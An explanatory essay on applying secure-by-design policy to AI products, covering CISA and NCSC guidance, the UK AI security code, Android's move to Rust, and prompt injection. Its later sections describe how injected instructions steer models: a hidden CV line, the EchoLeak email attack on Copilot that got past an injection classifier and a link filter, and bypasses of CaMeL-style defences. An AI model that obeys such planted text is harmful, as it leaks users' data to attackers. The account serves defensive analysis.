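# Secure by design for AI: making AI vendors responsible for security

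## What secure by design means and why it puts the burden on vendors

Secure by design is the computer security principle that the companies that make a technology, rather than the organisations and people who use it, should do most of the work of protecting it from attackers. It was first developed for ordinary software, and governments extended it to artificial intelligence in 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's cyber defence agency, has been its main sponsor. The UK's national cyber security authority, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), signed CISA's main text on the principle, and the two agencies jointly issued guidelines for AI systems in November 2023.

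The vendor, which official texts usually call the "manufacturer", is any company that makes or supplies the product, whether that is an AI model or something containing one. The customer is the organisation that buys and runs the product. The end user is the person who gives it inputs and receives its outputs.

The standard definitions come from *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a paper that CISA and partner agencies published in April 2023 and expanded that October. A product is secure by design if its vendor built it in a way that "reasonably protects" against attackers who try to get into devices, data or connected infrastructure. The vendor must also have made its customers' security a core business goal before development began. Secure by default, which the agencies class as a form of secure by design, means that a product is "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques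 out of the box without added charge." The important protections are on when the customer first starts the product, and the price includes them.

Lostri and Sherman (2024), in *“Security by Design” in Practice*, interviewed experts at Google, Microsoft, CISA and other organisations. Those outside CISA saw little meaningful difference between "secure by design" and "secure by default", since defaults also have to be designed. The narrower term, "secure by default", does have one practical use, because a customer can check defaults on the day of purchase, such as whether the second login step is on or the activity log costs extra, but cannot see the design choices in the code.

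Both terms concern attacks on a product, not the harm a product may do to others. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws the usual distinction, assigning deliberate attempts to subvert or steal from a system to security, and failures without malice, such as bugs or badly specified goals, to safety. It is a security failure if an outsider tricks a company's AI assistant into handing over customer files, and a safety failure if the assistant recommends a dangerous dose of medicine without an attacker's involvement. Misuse doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a malicious person may get harmful help from a system without breaking into anything. Confusingly, CISA often writes about "safe" products, but a footnote in the joint paper restricts "safety" to protecting customers from malicious cyber activity.

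### Origins

The idea is older than CISA's campaign. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among their principles for secure systems. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) says in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy* that he has called for making software vendors liable since at least 2003. The US government took up the cause in early 2023.

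In *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, a speech at Carnegie Mellon University on 27 February 2023, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, argued that vendors should be responsible for security. She said they were using the public as "their crash test dummies". For the first half of the twentieth century, she said, people blamed car accidents solely on bad drivers. Now every car has seatbelts and airbags, and no buyer would accept paying extra for them. In computing, she argued, people still blame a hacked company for failing to install a patch and seldom ask why the product needed so many patches.

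The comparison with car safety is more useful for assigning blame than for explaining the engineering. A crash test reproduces a physical event that stays the same from year to year, but attackers study the product and change their methods once a protection starts to work, so vendors have to keep testing for security.

Lawyers at Morrison Foerster, among others, took the speech as a preview of government policy in *The Biden Administration’s National Cybersecurity Strategy Calls for a Shift*, and the policy arrived within days. The White House said in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) that end users bear "too great a burden" and that more of it should fall to the "most capable and best-positioned actors". The joint paper followed on 13 April. In CISA's press release, *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023), NCSC chief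 executive Lindy Cameron hoped for a world where the burden of cyber risk "is no longer carried largely by the consumer".

The October edition grew from 14 pages to 36 (Wheeler, *Secure by Design*, 2023) after comments from hundreds of people, companies and trade associations. Agencies from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Norway and the Czech Republic joined the signatories, and the new text expressly applied the principles to AI systems and models. In the United States, President Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 departs from the 2023 aim of shifting liability towards software developers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) adds that under the earlier strategy the government wanted companies to help build more secure products, whereas it now looks to them to confront attackers directly.

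### What the joint paper asks of vendors

CISA and its partners group their demands under three principles, the first of which is that vendors should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. Vendors should judge themselves by how often customers come to harm, not by how much money or effort they put into security. One demand is that vendors stop shipping products with a shared default password and instead give each device its own strong password or require the installer to set one.

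The next principle is "radical transparency and accountability." When a vendor learns of a flaw in its product, it should publish a complete and accurate CVE record, which is the flaw's entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. The record should name the root cause, so outsiders can see which kinds of mistakes recur. The agencies warn against treating a high CVE count as a bad sign, because a vendor that searches its old code harder will at first report more flaws.

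The remaining principle is leadership from the top. Technical staff can rarely delay a launch or change a budget, so the agencies want senior executives to lead the work and treat it as a business matter. A publicly traded vendor, for instance, should include a section on its secure by design work in its annual report, much as carmakers report on passenger safety.

The paper's most distinctive proposal concerns "hardening guides". Many vendors ship a product with loose settings and publish one of these guides, which lists the steps a customer can take to make the product safe. Customers often do not know the guide exists, and those who find it may lack the expertise to follow it. Some guides come from engineers who do not know how attackers work, so even customers who follow them gain little. Every customer repeats the same work at its own expense, and attackers can read the guide as a list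 of weak points.

The agencies want the product to arrive locked down instead, with a "loosening guide" that explains in plain language which protections a customer may relax and what risk follows from each change. An AI assistant, for example, might arrive able to read a company's mail but not send any, and the guide would explain what could go wrong if an administrator allowed sending. An organisation that does nothing keeps the safe version. It can still choose the risky one, but it has to make that decision deliberately, preferably at the level of its senior executives.

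### The argument and its objections

Reduced to its steps, the case for moving the burden runs as follows:

1. Customers and end users mostly cannot see the flaws in a product or repair them.
2. Vendors can, and the work costs least at the design stage.
3. Vendors now leave much of the cost of insecurity to their customers.
4. Responsibility should rest with whoever is best placed to reduce the risk.

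It follows that most of the burden should move to vendors.

An obvious objection to the claim about customers is that many break-ins seem to be caused by customers, who misconfigure products and ignore updates. Google's *The US Government says companies should take more responsibility for cyberattacks* (2023), a post that endorsed CISA's campaign, identifies known flaws, some of them unpatched for years, as the most significant source of compromise. In many of those cases, a fix presumably existed but the customer hadn't installed it.

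CISA and its partners argue that common customer errors are evidence about the design. If thousands of administrators leave the same protection off, the vendor should turn it on by default, make updates easy, and have the product warn repeatedly, like a seatbelt chime, when protection is off. After a break-in, a vendor that points to an unused security feature should explain whether it would have stopped the attack, and consider including it free and on by default.

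Figures on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, give this reply some support. Easterly reported that 95% of Apple's iCloud users had it and that Apple made it the default. Fewer than 3% of Twitter users and about a quarter of Microsoft's business customers had it. These are different populations using different products, so the gap overstates the effect of the default alone, and the figures don't show whether break-ins fell. Still, it seems unlikely that Apple's customers are careful enough to explain the whole gap.

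The agencies concede that this reply has a limit, because some customers have been "unwilling or unable" to give up outdated network protocols, whatever the vendor offers. Customers also keep some responsibility. The agencies' joint paper says the burden should not fall *solely* on customers, and the agencies ask them to question vendors before they buy and to fund their own defences.

Secure by design puts the burden on vendors partly because a few vendors can do once what millions of customers would otherwise do separately. The agencies also write that a large share of flaws comes from a small number of root causes, which a vendor can remove throughout a product instead of patching each flaw as it turns up. They admit that this may raise development costs, but they expect lower maintenance and patching costs to make up for it in the long run.

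That expectation is least convincing for a small company, which may not survive long enough to benefit. The agencies grant that smaller vendors "may struggle to implement many of these suggestions", and they hope the industry will make good tools widely available. Wheeler, writing for the Open Source Security Foundation, judged that the paper is aimed mainly at large vendors and that parts of it may be impractical for open-source developers, whose users often pay them nothing.

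In interviews by Lostri and Sherman, Google's experts said that most companies can't afford secure infrastructure, so the biggest vendors should carry most of the burden. CISA's officials were more sceptical that size matters so much. They said that rewriting software in a safer language costs a lot, but configuring a database securely from the start costs far less. Both can be right, because a small vendor can be excused from the expensive measures but has little excuse for using a shared default password.

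Vendors pass security costs on to customers, who install patches and work through hardening guides at their own expense. Some vendors also charge extra for protections such as activity logs and single sign-on, which lets a company manage all its staff logins in one place. Vendors argue that security competes with features and price, and that few customers ask for it. The interviewees largely agreed that demand is weak and named the rush to market as the biggest obstacle.

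CISA and its partners argue that customers will not ask for a protection they do not understand, and that vendors do not charge extra for keeping data intact, although that costs money too. They want the base price to include security, as a car's price includes seatbelts. A customer who would have risked buying a cheaper, less secure product then has to pay for protection anyway. The White House gave the best justification for this when it said that one person's errant click can have consequences for the whole country, which means the risk does not fall only on the customer. But none of this gives a vendor a commercial reason to comply while its rivals release products sooner.

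Although vendors are best placed to improve security, they cannot prevent every vulnerability. The agencies state that secure-by-design products "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities", and the White House acknowledged the same about even the most advanced security programmes. Customers will therefore face some residual risk, the risk left after the vendor has applied every protection it can, however duties are divided. The argument supports moving most of the burden to vendors, but it leaves open who should carry the residual risk.

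### Evidence from Android

Google's Android operating system offers the clearest test of whether a design choice can remove a whole class of flaws, in this case memory-safety flaws. These are mistakes that let a program read or write memory it should not touch, which an attacker can often exploit to take control. C and C++ leave it to the programmer to avoid these mistakes, while memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically. Easterly put memory-safety flaws at around two-thirds of known software vulnerabilities.

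Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. It did not rewrite the old C and C++ code (Help Net Security, *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here’s why*). Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 24% of all Android flaws over six years (Google, 2024). In 2025 the share dropped below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* by Vander Stoep (2025), a member of the Android team.

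The share of memory-safety flaws could fall simply because other flaws increased, so the absolute numbers matter more. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. If the shares and counts cover the same flaws, the total number of flaws also fell, from about 290 to fewer than 210.

Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in C and C++. He calls this a reduction of more than a thousandfold. Rust almost certainly has fewer of these flaws, but the ratio is imprecise because it rests on a single flaw, and people have had far longer to find mistakes in the older code.

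His figures are also relevant to cost. Google's developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. This supports the agencies' view that early investment pays for itself, but the evidence comes from one very rich company measuring its own engineers, who did not choose at random which parts to write in Rust.

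The single Rust flaw was in image-handling code, and Google caught it before release. Even if it had shipped, a separate protection in Android's memory system would have made it unexploitable on devices that use it. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can perform operations that the language cannot fully check. Google therefore keeps its other layers of defence.

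Other classes of flaw have not gone away either. *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers Google's update for November 2026. The worst of the flaws it fixed would have let an attacker run code on a phone remotely without its owner doing anything, according to *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). A monthly total mixes every kind of flaw and depends on how hard people are looking, so it does not contradict the long decline in memory-safety flaws. None of these counts measures how many phones attackers broke into. The decline does show that a vendor can shrink a major class of flaws through a decision its customers never see. Google had an advantage because a machine can check the rules of memory safety before a program runs.

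## Which AI company owes what to whom

Google could change how its engineers wrote Android without asking anyone else, but an AI product usually involves several companies. The model developer trains the model, the system builder turns it into a product, and the customer connects that product to its own staff and data. When an attacker gets in, each company can plausibly blame another.

Governments' main attempt to divide these responsibilities is NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023. The guidelines apply the joint paper's three principles to all kinds of machine learning, and CISA stressed that they are not just for the most advanced models. They list duties for four stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

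### Duties at each stage

As part of secure design, a company that uses a model from another source should treat the file as untrusted code, scan it, and load it in an isolated environment. Some file formats can hold both the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and instructions that run when a computer loads the model. The agencies cite a published demonstration against TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, in which the malicious code sits inside one layer of the model.

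At the design stage, the vendor also has a duty of "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what it needs. If the AI can change files or send output to other systems, the vendor should restrict those actions. The vendor should also explain the riskier capabilities to users and require them to opt in before using them.

During development, a company should hold its AI suppliers to the security standards it applies to other software. For a mission-critical system, it should have an alternative ready in case a supplier doesn't meet those standards. This is demanding for a business that depends on one model, since a replacement may behave differently. Companies should also document where their training data came from, what the model is for and how it may fail.

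Before releasing a system, a vendor should give it an "appropriate and effective" security evaluation, such as red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses. The agencies set no pass mark and do not require an outside tester. They are much firmer about audit logs, saying that customers and users should get high-quality logs "at no extra charge" so that they can investigate incidents.

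Once the system is running, the vendor should monitor and log its inputs, within the limits of privacy law, and turn on automatic updates by default. A new model, or even a reworded prompt, can change how a product behaves, so the agencies want vendors to treat a major update as a new version. They also suggest letting customers preview a new model or stay on a numbered version of the interface. These requests conflict a little, because an automatic update fixes a vulnerability quickly but may also change answers that a customer has spent months checking.

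### Who answers for whom

A "provider" under the guidelines is any person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. So a hospital that commissions an AI assistant and puts it into service under the hospital's name is a provider, even if it employs no programmers.

The word "user" covers both end users and any provider that builds someone else's AI component into its own product. The agencies argue that neither group usually has the visibility or expertise to understand the risks of what it uses, let alone deal with them. Providers of components should therefore "take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further down the supply chain". So a model developer is responsible to both the start-up that builds on its model and the start-up's customers.

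Under the guidelines, providers should build in protections "where possible" and make the most secure setting the default. If they cannot mitigate a risk, they should tell users further down the chain what risks those users, and their own users in turn, are accepting, and advise them on how to use the component securely.

The agencies make providers responsible because users can't evaluate the risks, yet this clause hands users the risks that providers found too hard to mitigate. Advice on secure use can easily become a hardening guide. The provider also decides which risks it cannot mitigate, and without a test for this, it may include risks that are only too expensive to mitigate. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, is an obvious candidate for the clause.

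Still, a customer who knows about a residual risk can refuse to connect the product to sensitive data. For the warning to help, it has to come before the purchase and be specific enough to change the customer's decision. The agencies say that companies should treat AI security risks as critical where a compromise could, for example, leak confidential data or cause widespread physical damage, but they do not say that a provider should hold a product back if it cannot mitigate a critical risk.

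Claire W explains in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, an NCSC blog post, that the agencies wrote mainly for providers who use models hosted by an organisation or reach them through external interfaces. Many of these readers are system builders, and therefore customers of a model developer. In the guidelines, the agencies tell them to examine a model developer's security before choosing it, but also describe them as users who typically cannot see enough to judge. A small system builder also has little power over a large model developer, so it depends on the developer accepting its own duties as a provider.

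### A hospital and its suppliers

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that answers patients' questions and books their appointments. The start-up that built it downloaded another company's model and runs it on its own servers. Under the guidelines, the start-up is a provider to the hospital and a user of the model developer's component.

The model file contains hidden code that lets an attacker into the start-up's servers. The model developer should have protected the file and published its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the tampering happened after publication, comparing fingerprints would have revealed it, and a start-up that didn't check bears most of the blame. If an attacker altered the file before the developer computed the hash, the fingerprint matches the bad file, and the developer is mainly at fault. Either way, the start-up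 should have scanned and isolated the file, which the hospital never saw.

By default, the assistant also has access to every patient's full record, though it needs only the appointment calendar. The start-up is at fault because it chose that default, and the model developer could not have known what the start-up would connect. Responsibility would shift if the start-up had limited the default access to the calendar and a hospital administrator had expanded it after reading a clear warning.

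After the break-in, the hospital asks which records the attacker opened and learns that logs come only with the premium plan. The start-up has clearly violated the guidelines by charging extra for logs. If the start-up had instead used the model through the developer's servers, and the developer had charged it extra for logs, the developer would have wronged the start-up in the same way.

### Openly released models

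The start-up might never have dealt with the model developer, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor inputs, block abusive accounts and replace a faulty version, but it can't do any of this for copies that other people run on their own machines.

Cable and Black led CISA's work on open-source security in 2024, when they set out the agency's position in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*. They divide harms by whether the person running the model intends them. Someone who runs a model to carry out cyberattacks will get round many of the protections its developer built in, so Cable and Black look to other defences, above all making the software under attack secure by design.

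An electricity company that unknowingly runs a vulnerable model wants the protection to work, so the developer can do more. It can build the model to resist common kinds of flaw, and train it on public data or in a way that outsiders can verify.

If a developer publishes the weights and training code but not the training data, users can do little to find or fix vulnerabilities. Cable and Black conclude that such developers "have a responsibility" to ensure that their models' outputs are safe, secure and trustworthy. As in the guidelines, responsibility goes to whoever can see the problem, so developers have more of it when they disclose less. But "ensure" is too strong, because a developer can test thoroughly before release and publish a corrected version later, but it cannot make anyone install the correction, and users who retrain the model may undo its protections.

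CISA's July 2026 guide to open-source software for federal agencies addresses the buyer's responsibilities. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), organisations should check whether they can see enough of an open model's training data and training process before they deploy it. If they can't, they should treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage the risk more strictly.

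Ordinary open-source code lets a buyer inspect the product instead of trusting the vendor. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* quotes the guide's explanation that open-source licences for AI do not require enough transparency for such inspection. Black, who has since left CISA, welcomed the guide and singled out its advice on putting unverifiable models on sensitive networks.

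The two positions are compatible, since a buyer must act when the developer has not done its part. But in practice the organisation that downloads the model has to do the checking, and if the download was free, it may have no supplier to complain to.

### What the signatures mean

Twenty-three agencies and ministries from 18 countries, including the NCSC and CISA, signed the 2023 guidelines. NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists signatories from all the G7 countries, as well as Chile, Nigeria and Singapore. In the same announcement, Alejandro Mayorkas, then US homeland security secretary, called the guidelines a "historic agreement".

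Insurance Journal (2023) described the joint guidelines from the NCSC and CISA as non-binding and mostly general. In the same report, Easterly valued them as the first affirmation that AI should not just be about "cool features", speed to market and lower costs. An agency that co-signs the guidelines endorses their recommendations, but does not commit its government to inspect vendors, punish them or pass a law. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* notes that regulators may use the text to judge what counts as "reasonable" security. The NCSC and CISA promised to review the guidelines regularly, but they supply them "as is" and disclaim liability for their use.

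The agencies thank 17 organisations for contributing, among them Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. An acknowledgement commits a company to even less than a signature, because it records only that the company helped, not that it agreed with every line or will follow any of them. It may still have some use in an argument, because a vendor that helped with a document calling for free audit logs would find it awkward to call free logs unreasonable.

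### Thirteen principles and named roles

The guidelines describe good practice but don't always make clear which company should carry it out. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) assigns most tasks to named roles. The Code is voluntary. Each of its 13 principles has several provisions, which use "shall" for requirements on those who adopt the Code and "should" for recommendations. The Code also adds a fifth stage to the guidelines' four: end of life, when a company retires a model or passes it on.

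Under the Code, a Developer creates or adapts a model or system. A System Operator deploys one in its own infrastructure, or does so for other organisations under contract. A Data Custodian controls data permissions and integrity. End-users and "affected entities" (people and technologies that may never use the system) mostly receive protection and have few duties. One organisation can hold several roles.

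These roles distinguish vendors from customers better than they distinguish one vendor from another. In the hospital example, the model developer and the start-up are both Developers, so the Code does little to settle a dispute between them. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the government commissioned, helps somewhat. Under the guide, a company's duties may depend on whether it trains its own model, fine-tunes someone else's or uses one through an interface. A company that resells models without developing or deploying them is probably outside the Code, though other UK codes may cover it.

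The UK government consulted on a draft code from May to August 2024 and received 123 responses. According to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan to publish a voluntary code and then turn it into a global standard. Support for the draft's 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures measure approval among interested organisations and individuals, not how many companies will comply.

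The division of roles was much less popular, with 62% in favour and 29% against. The most common complaint was that the list of roles was too short. The government added affected entities to the list and widened "Developer" to include those who adapt a model, partly to reflect how open-source AI works. When asked whether the draft gave enough detail, 45% of respondents said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. The government incorrectly described the 45% as a majority, but commissioned the implementation guide in response to the feedback.

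Some respondents found individual principles too burdensome. Others objected that the draft's testing rules were too prescriptive when no international framework for red teaming existed. The government cut those rules back. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs and other impacts, 62% expected some, but very few supplied figures. The government replied that it believes a successful attack costs more than good security, but that is hard to test without figures.

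Opponents of the plan mostly argued either that another standard was unnecessary or that the requirements should be compulsory immediately. The government cited broad support for its approach when it declined to make them compulsory, but a respondent could support a voluntary code and still want binding rules later.

The government then took the Code to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), adopted that December as EN 304 223, keeps the 13 principles and nearly all the wording. It also links the roles to the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a Developer can be a "provider" and a System Operator can be a "deployer". An operator that changes the system can also become a provider. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standard. ETSI (2026) presented the standard as a baseline for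 the whole supply chain, "from vendors to integrators and operators".

### What the customer now has to do

Some vendor duties are firmer in the standard than in the guidelines. The standard requires developers to test everything they release, provide security updates where possible, and record where they got public training data, since attackers may have planted false material in it. It also requires them to publish hashes for the model components they share, which the UK draft only recommended.

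On balance, though, duties moved towards the customer. Neither the Code nor the ETSI standard contains the 2023 rule that component providers are responsible for the security of everyone further down the supply chain, or the demands for secure default settings and free logs. However, the UK government treats its Code as an addendum to a separate code for software, so UK vendors may face similar demands under that code.

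The hospital that buys the assistant would be a System Operator. It must investigate the start-up's security, test the assistant before using it, and log what the system and its users do. It also shares the duty, which the guidelines placed on the start-up, to keep the assistant's permissions narrow. If the hospital knowingly picks a poorly documented model, it must justify the choice in writing and show the justification to its end users.

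System Operators shall now be told of any threat that Developers cannot resolve, and shall warn end users in turn. Each warning should describe the risk in detail, its possible effects and the recommended response. This is more informative than the 2023 clause, but the hospital now has to explain to its nurses a flaw that neither it nor the start-up can fix.

Some of this makes sense, because only the hospital knows which records are sensitive and how its staff will use the assistant, and a test on its own network can find problems the start-up would never see. If the start-up installs and runs the product under contract, it may also count as a System Operator, and the two would then have to agree on who keeps the logs.

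The weak point is access to information. The hospital must investigate its supplier, but Developers only "should" share their documentation and test results with customers. They must, however, support the hospital's own testing and supply what it needs to write guidance for end users. The UK government chose "should" for documentation because some Developers might find sharing it complicated.

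## Whether AI can be secured by design like other software

The guidelines and the UK code assume that a vendor who does the necessary security work can make an AI product reasonably secure. CISA had defended that assumption in August 2023 in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. In it, Christine Lai, the agency's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser, argued that AI "is a type of software system".

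Lai and Spring argue that weaknesses specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because attackers already know how to break in through flaws in ordinary code. For example, someone who wants a security camera to miss an intruder can look for an image that fools the recognition model, or can break into the computer that runs the model and change its output. Lai and Spring also complain that AI engineers have skipped practices that other programmers follow. This builds up technical debt, meaning shortcuts that take more work to fix later, and they call AI the "high interest credit card" of such debt.

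They ask AI vendors for:

- CVE identifiers for flaws in AI systems
- a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of a product's components, covering models and what they depend on, including data
- memory-safe languages and protection against hidden code in any system that processes model files
- privacy by default
- the usual practices for testing, handling incidents and retiring old products

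Vendors can do nearly all of this with existing methods, though an inventory is less informative for a model trained on much of the public web than for a program built from a few dozen libraries.

Lai and Spring concede that some problems will remain. Inputs designed to make a model misclassify them are "practically different" from the malformed inputs that programmers already know how to reject. Attackers can also extract training data from some models, so a cautious organisation would guard a model as strictly as its training data. A hospital that did so could hardly offer the public a model trained on patient records. The article does not mention prompt injection, which has since become the best argument against treating AI like other software.

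### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

In December 2025 David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, set out the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that vendors have largely learned to prevent.

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a box meant for ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs them. The attack works when a website's code pastes the visitor's text into its own command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which gives the database a command with a gap for the visitor's text. The database determines the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as data.

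Language models have no equivalent of the gap. David C uses the example of a recruitment tool, which works roughly like this:

1. The system builder writes an instruction asking the model to judge whether a CV meets the job's requirements.
2. The tool joins a candidate's CV to the instruction and gives the model both as a single text.
3. The model processes the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. It has no separate channel for commands.
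4. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application. That line influences the prediction too, and the model may follow it.

The builder can put tags around the CV to mark it as data, and the model developer can train the model to give the builder's instructions priority. But the tags are also tokens, and training only changes how likely the model is to follow instructions in the CV. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute this weakness to natural language's lack of a formal grammar like SQL's, which lets a database tell commands from data.

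David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its special privileges for the attacker. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that they cannot fix this flaw in a language model and should limit the damage instead. He tells buyers to be wary of any seller who claims a product can "stop" prompt injection.

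This argument is about how current models work, and it doesn't rule out a future model that separates instructions from data. Models have improved. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test cases containing injected instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any added defence. They caution that the attacks came from a fixed set and that participants in a large competition had found successful attacks on every leading model tested.

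The caution is justified because researchers in 2025 broke most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks to each one. Narisetty and colleagues note that OpenAI itself considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's email and documents. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot could leak confidential data when it drew on that email, without the employee clicking on anything.

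Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this general kind. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past several safeguards in turn, including a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions and a filter on links. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Copilot's default settings left it open to the attack. Customers who had not changed those settings were therefore at risk, which is a failure of secure by default under the agencies' definition.

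Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and a CVE identifier, which Lai and Spring had asked vendors to assign. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* says there was no evidence of malicious use.

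The Copilot case strongly supports making vendors responsible for security. No customer could have inspected or repaired Copilot's safeguards, and Microsoft repaired them for everyone at once. But customers also had to wait for Microsoft, and they used a vulnerable product for about four months after the company learned of the flaw. The CVE record is less useful than it would be for ordinary software because the entry on GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists no version number for Copilot. Customers therefore cannot use it to check whether their copy needs an update.

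EchoLeak also followed a known pattern, which Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, had already seen in a dozen products. Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the danger arises whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Microsoft closed one route through Copilot, but it could not make the underlying model immune to hidden instructions. Vendors that fix such routes one product at a time are doing the endless patching that secure by design was supposed to replace.

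### Designing around an unreliable model

The best defense of secure by design is that engineers often build dependable systems from undependable parts. A vendor can assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and use ordinary software to restrict what it can reach and do. This matters most for agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending mail or changing files. Willison quotes a 2025 paper on agent design that calls for making it impossible for untrusted text, once an agent has read it, to trigger any consequential action. David C similarly recommends that a model processing someone's text have only the privileges that person would have. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the vendor would let the stranger do.

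CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich published in March 2025, gives the agent more freedom. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document.

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it.
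2. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and extracts the details. It has no tools, so a hidden instruction can't make it send anything itself.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. It records that the address came from the notes, which an attacker may have altered.
4. Before the document goes out, the software applies a rule, for example that documents may go only to trusted addresses. If it does not recognise the address, it can ask the user to approve the message.

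Willison had proposed the two models in 2023. The CaMeL paper pointed out that his version still let an attacker plant a false address in the notes, and CaMeL added the tracking and the rules to prevent this.

In AgentDojo, a standard test, agents carry out simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that a system with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. The system with CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it more expensive to run.

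A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable, but CaMeL's developers acknowledge another drawback. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and users who get too many approval requests start agreeing to everything. If the vendor leaves that work to customers, they have to secure the product themselves, as they do with a hardening guide. Willison hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults, which secure by design would require.

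### What later tests found

Studies from 2026 suggest that securing an agent by design reduces its usefulness more when its tasks are harder to plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates industrial maintenance work to specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, so it could not add a step when a result showed one was needed.

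This problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planning model must prepare for windows and pop-ups it cannot see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best commercial models kept at most 57% of their normal performance under such a design. A narrow product with predictable tasks can therefore work under strict limits more easily than a general assistant can.

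CaMeL's protection also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database and another sent a summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent separately. But the coordinating agent put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. A line an attacker had put in the database caused the system to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

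Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, so the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. In a test based on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the remedy. On AssetOpsBench, the remedy lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average. The results cover agents arranged in a simple hierarchy, and the software still misses some indirect ways untrusted data can influence a supposedly trusted value.

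Foerster and colleagues found a different way to bypass the design. An attacker who can't add a step to the plan may still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. For example, if the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an attacker can get the agent to click on a malicious advertisement that looks like one.

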